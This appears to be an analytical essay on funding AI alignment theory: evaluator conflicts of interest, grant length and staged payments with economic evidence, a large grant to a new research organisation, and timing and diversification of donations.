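### One circle, paid by the dollar

Evaluators can disagree about projects and still share the assumptions that matter most. The seven people confirmed for the first round when it launched included Habryka, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and Caleb Parikh, who runs two of the funds contributing money. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, and several of the others have written there for years. Habryka personally chooses the evaluators, except those that funders bring. He knows many people in the field, but someone outside it has no obvious way to become an evaluator.

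This group probably understands agent foundations better than an ordinary panel would. But, as with the backers of Timaeus, several endorsements from people who know each other well may not be independent evidence. Recruiting people from elsewhere doesn't solve this problem by itself. The Fairness Track did that, but the funder deferred to those recruits for only about 5% of the money.

Close ties also create conflicts of interest. In 2025 MIRI was recommended for $1.6 million in a round where its two leaders were recommenders, though nearly all of it came from the Freedom Track, where neither was a recommender. Lightcone Infrastructure was recommended for $1.3 million in the same round. It now selects evaluators, rates applications and takes a fee, and its chief executive also recommends grants. A funder should ask how evaluators handle applications from their own organisations.

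The fees add a weaker incentive. If funders send $3 million through an evaluator, the evaluator earns $60,000, whether the money goes to three large organisations or to sixty theorists whose work it has to read separately. Evaluators also earn more if they persuade funders to trust them, and less if they say the remaining projects aren't worth funding. Without pay, though, the platform would have to rely on volunteers like Larks, who eventually gave up. A fixed payment for each round, or for each project investigated, would be better for funding theory.

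Mowshowitz worries that becoming known as someone who can direct millions of dollars will change how people talk to him. He says this hasn't happened in his years with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Theorists could be more vulnerable because the people they normally ask for honest criticism might also control their funding.

Nobody can veto a grant on Lightcone Commons, although its nonprofit can refuse to handle the payment. The grantmaker who considers interpretability harmful can argue against funding it, but can't stop others from funding it. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) suspects that the field is returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022 and asks what Lightcone Commons could do to make it go better this time. It could take the modest step of reviving an S-Process feature that lets recommenders publicly mark grants they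 oppose, so that donors would at least know someone had objected.

Having several funders doesn't protect the platform much from a crash in AI shares, because Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the $24.3 million tentatively pledged to the first round. Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person got an estimate of 10% from an AI model and thought it was too low.

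The Survival and Flourishing Fund could test its method more easily than most funders. It has each recommender's curves, so it could rerun an old round, such as the one from 2023, which is already three years old, using only the averages and see which projects would have gained or lost money. Independent experts could then compare how those projects turned out.

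## Grant size, length and stopping rules for long-horizon work

After choosing a theory project, a funder must decide how much to give, for how long, and what would end the funding. These terms can affect which problems researchers choose. A theorist with six months of funding and a review at the end has good reason to pick a small theorem they are sure they can prove in time, even if a harder question matters more.

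### Why early failure should not end the funding

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models how to pay someone to explore new methods instead of repeating familiar ones. The person works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The conventional method has a known chance of success. The new method's chance is unknown and initially expected to be lower, but one success would show that the new method is probably better. The best way to explore is to try the new method in the first period, keep it after a success, and return to the conventional method after a failure.

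Suppose a conventional method works half the time, and one success with a new method would raise its estimated chance of success to 80%. Over two periods, trying the new method first is worthwhile if its initial chance of success is at least 38.5%. Any expected loss in the first period is justified by information that is useful in the second. With more periods, an even larger expected loss is worth accepting.

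The person doing the work may suffer for failing. A funder who rewards success in the first period encourages the conventional method, because it is more likely to succeed straight away. Manso shows that the cheapest contract that leads someone to explore pays nothing for success in the first period alone, but pays for success in the second, even after a failure in the first. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even reward early failure, because that failure is evidence that the person tried the new method.

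A series of short contracts is a more expensive way to get people to explore than one long contract, and sometimes it can't work at all. Threatening to end the contract after a failure discourages idleness but also makes the conventional method more attractive.

The main reward for a theorist on a grant is renewal, so a first renewal should not depend on success. But Manso's model assumes that everyone can tell success from failure at the end of each period, and funders of alignment theory may be unable to do so even after five years. His argument for tolerating early failure therefore applies better to these grants than his argument for rewarding later success.

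### The Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US nonprofit, funds biologists on terms close to those Manso recommends. In the 1990s, it appointed most of its investigators for five years and let them change direction freely. If it decided not to renew an appointment, it kept paying for two more years. The first review was lenient. About 16% of investigators lost their appointments then, compared with 28% of the remaining investigators at the second review. A scientist's output helped predict the decision only at the second review. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project and stopped if the NIH did not renew it.

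*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 early-career prize winners who worked in similar fields and relied heavily on NIH funding. At the start, the HHMI scientists had already published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

To make the comparison fairer, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as publications, NIH funding and career stage. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists. For most outcomes, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

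| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | +55% |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | +97% |
| Papers that did worse than any the scientist had published before | about +35% |

The rise in failures suggests that the investigators took more risks. That rise is hard to explain if HHMI simply picked people who were about to do well. The two groups' output stayed similar for about three years, and HHMI's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who compared the groups at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit.

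But the matching could use only what was on record. HHMI's judges may have spotted people who were about to try something new anyway. HHMI also gave its investigators generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The study cannot separate the effect of longer funding from that of freedom, money or expert feedback. Manso was also testing his own theory.

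To study grant length separately, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at major US research universities how a hypothetical grant would change their work, varying its size and length at random. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. Making a grant 15–30% longer or larger changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 to have a grant last another year.

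Answers about a hypothetical grant are weaker evidence than behaviour, but this experiment avoids the selection problem in the HHMI study. It suggests that a longer grant helps most when the researcher already has a secure job, which few independent theorists have. A donor could offer some of that security by copying HHMI's phase-down. For a theorist who costs $100,000 a year, promising six more months of funding if the grant isn't renewed would cost at most $50,000.

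### Paying in stages

The main argument against tolerating failure is that it forces funders to keep paying for projects that aren't working. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) points out that a funder who promises to continue after a failure gives up the option to stop. That option is most valuable for the most uncertain projects, so tolerant funders tend to choose safer ones. If every funder competes for applicants by being tolerant, none may fund the most radical ideas. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, by the same authors, adds that investors can hardly learn the potential of a very new technology except by investing in stages.

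A theory agenda might need $200,000 for its first year and another $2 million to finish. A donor thinks there is a 10% chance that the agenda is sound, and would value it at $40 million if it were sound and fully funded. Paying the full $2.2 million at once is worth $1.8 million on average after costs. The donor could instead pay $200,000 now and the remaining $2 million only if a sign specified in advance appears within the year, such as the theory correctly predicting the result of a new experiment.

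The table shows the average value after costs for signs of different quality, and for agendas that would be worth $20 million, $40 million or $100 million if sound.

| Terms | Sign appears if agenda is sound | Sign appears if it isn't | $20M agenda | $40M agenda | $100M agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.2M at once | – | – | −$0.2M | $1.8M | $7.8M |
| Staged, good sign | 90% | 10% | $1.2M | $3.0M | $8.4M |
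| Staged, fair sign | 60% | 10% | $0.7M | $1.9M | $5.5M |
| Staged, poor sign | 30% | 10% | $0.2M | $0.8M | $2.6M |
| Staged, coin flip | 50% | 50% | −$0.2M | $0.8M | $3.8M |

For the $20 million agenda, staging turns a bad grant into a good one, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf would expect. For the $100 million agenda, staging is worthwhile only if the sign is very reliable. If the sign wrongly appears for 10% of unsound agendas, it must appear for at least 57% of sound ones to justify staging a $40 million agenda, and for about 84% to justify staging a $100 million one. Donors who practise hits-based giving should therefore worry more about stopping a great project than about continuing a bad one.

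Funders of theoretical research are likely to end some good projects too early, because good work can look unimpressive for years. Open Philanthropy in effect funded MIRI in stages, and made a much larger second grant only after one reviewer praised MIRI's logical induction result. If MIRI had needed another year to reach that result, it might never have received the grant.

The table also assumes that a checkpoint doesn't change the work. If the team chose safer problems to pass it, and this cut the chance of a sound agenda from 10% to 8%, staging with the fair sign would be worth $1.4 million for the $40 million agenda, less than paying at once. But a team that misses its sign may find another funder, so a mistaken refusal is not always final.

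### Renewal without a finished theorem

HHMI asked investigators up for review for their five best papers and a short plan, and the first review mainly checked whether they had taken on new projects with uncertain results. A donor to alignment theory could ask for even less finished work:

- What did you try that failed, and what does the failure rule out?
- Which problem can you now state more exactly than you could a year ago?
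- Which of your earlier claims do you no longer believe?
- If you were starting today, would you choose this agenda again?
- What could happen in the next two years that would make you stop?

Someone who worked hard on an idea that failed can answer these questions well, while someone who did little will struggle with the first two. A fluent writer could still make a weak year sound good, so the donor should have an expert discuss one of the answers with the theorist in detail. The donor can use the last answer as a standard for the second review, which should be stricter.

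### $160 million for Resolution

Coefficient Giving made its $160 million grant to Resolution quickly, with few published conditions. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and neither organisation's announcement gives the length of the grant.

Resolution had planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. At 60 staff, the base alone is $1.8 million per person. Much of the money will presumably pay for computing power, because the plan is to automate a large part of alignment theory by having AI models work on informal mathematics and run experiments. People would still guide the choice of problems, since the founders think today's models have less research judgment than the best scientists. The founders are not confident that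 automation will work in time.

Coefficient Giving cites several reasons for making larger and faster grants. Its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents and fast revenue growth at AI companies. Coefficient also expects other donors to bring much more money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links that money to two stock market listings, one of which, Anthropic's, took place in November. New organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient thinks a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

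The hiring condition tests whether good researchers want to join Resolution, and the computing condition tests whether it can use more machines. Both help keep money from sitting idle, but an organisation with a mistaken theory could still meet them.

These terms have a good defence, because they leave Resolution's researchers free to explore, and a research milestone could do more harm than good if no early sign in this field is reliable. Coefficient is in effect funding people, as HHMI does. That seems reasonable for a first grant, but Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target if it can show that it is successfully exploring many lines of research in parallel. That makes the $160 million the first stage of a bet of $1 billion or more, and the result that would justify the rest is still vague. Future funders should ask Resolution to define that result precisely now,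 before anyone knows how the research turns out. It could, for example, list predictions about neural network training that follow from its theories but not from rival explanations.

### Slow theory when AI may arrive soon

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that research needing decades can still be worth doing if powerful AI arrives within a few years, because future AI researchers could finish it. People would first need to develop an agenda far enough to tell those systems what to work on. Otherwise they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. On this view, even a very incomplete theory is useful.

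One commenter on Nesov's post thought that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. The commenter argued that it takes time away from work on existing AI systems or policy, and that a flawed theory could mislead future AI researchers. They also suspected that theorists favor Nesov's argument because it justifies what they already do.

The size of the loss depends on how much AI speeds up the work. If there is a 20% chance each year that AI advances too far for new theory to help, a ten-year agenda has an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of finishing in time, which is close to the commenter's tenfold cut. If AI shortened the work to three years, the chance would be 51%.

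AI systems can now write research-level proofs, so Nesov's argument is stronger than it was in 2025. But someone also has to direct those systems to work on the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic argued in the same discussion that AI companies' leaders will direct most AI researchers, so theorists need to win their respect. John Wentworth replied that outsiders can use publicly available models themselves. That may become harder, since Resolution expects some of the most capable models to stay unavailable to most people for long periods, and thinks it may need strong security to access them.

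A donor who agrees with Nesov should pay for work that someone else can continue, with exact definitions, open problems and a record of what failed. Even a brilliant theorist is a poor choice for this donor if they keep most of the agenda in their head. A donor who agrees with the critic should mainly fund research that could affect AI systems within two or three years.

### Giving now or later

Attempts to calculate the best rate of spending have given very different answers. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated the actual rate at no more than 3%. A rival model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, puts the best rate at or below 5% even if advanced AI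 comes soon, though its author says the model is wrong and only hopes it is wrong in harmless ways.

In most of Cook and Corlouer's cases, the best schedule does only 5–15% more good than spending just the interest. That is a small gain compared with the uncertainty about which theory agendas will work, so a donor should probably spend more effort on choosing projects than on timing.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is a rough research note that considers money and labour separately. It says the most important scenarios for reducing the risk of an AI takeover are those in which AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. People who can do useful work immediately have the most influence if this happens early in that range. Money has more influence if it happens later, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly.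 By then, funders might also be able to pay for AI systems to do research, and could add them much faster than human researchers.

This seems to conflict with Coefficient's view that money is worth more now, but both depend on how quickly organisations can grow. Coefficient wants to build organisations that can use a lot of money later. It does the same in global health. Reid writes that funders do the most good by smoothing their spending over time, and that Coefficient is therefore bringing its spending forward before more donors arrive.

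The best time to give also depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) includes among the considerations serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Much of alignment theory has to be done in sequence, since nobody can prove a theorem about a concept before someone has defined it, so adding researchers later can't fully make up for a late start. A donor could pay theorists' salaries now and save some money for computing power, which may buy far more research in two years. Resolution's conditional $52 million partly works this way.

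### Agendas that could fail together

Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, any of which could fail. Spreading money this way protects a donor less when the bets rely on the same assumption. If five agendas each have an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. But suppose all five rely on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, and that if it is true, each independently has a 50% chance of success. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 19%.

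Most of Resolution's bets assume that there will be enough time before superintelligence arrives, that automation will help, and that theorems about simplified training will be useful for understanding real training. They also depend on one organisation, which has one funder and is led by Geoffrey Irving. Research directors will have a lot of freedom to run their own areas, which should preserve some differences in approach but can't remove these shared risks.

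The founders think combining the agendas will make each one more likely to succeed. For example, research on debate between AI systems needs learning theory to show which behaviour training can reach, and learning about an obstacle from one team may save another team a year. Suppose combining the five agendas in the example raised each one's chance of success from 50% to 70% when the shared assumption is true. The average number of successes would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, but the chance of at least one success would rise only from 19.4% to just under 20%, because all five would still fail if the assumption were false.

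A large organisation can also weaken the alternatives to it. Resolution acknowledges that it may recruit experienced researchers whom other groups need as founders, and that its preference for experienced staff could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. It hopes to partly offset this by supporting smaller groups and using its regranting budget.

A donor who wants to diversify can list each agenda's main assumptions and look for projects that would still be worthwhile if the most common assumption were false. If most of the portfolio depends on automated research, the donor might fund a theorist who makes progress without it. A portfolio that mostly needs ten more years might be balanced with work that AI developers could use next year, even if that work would be less valuable if there were more time.
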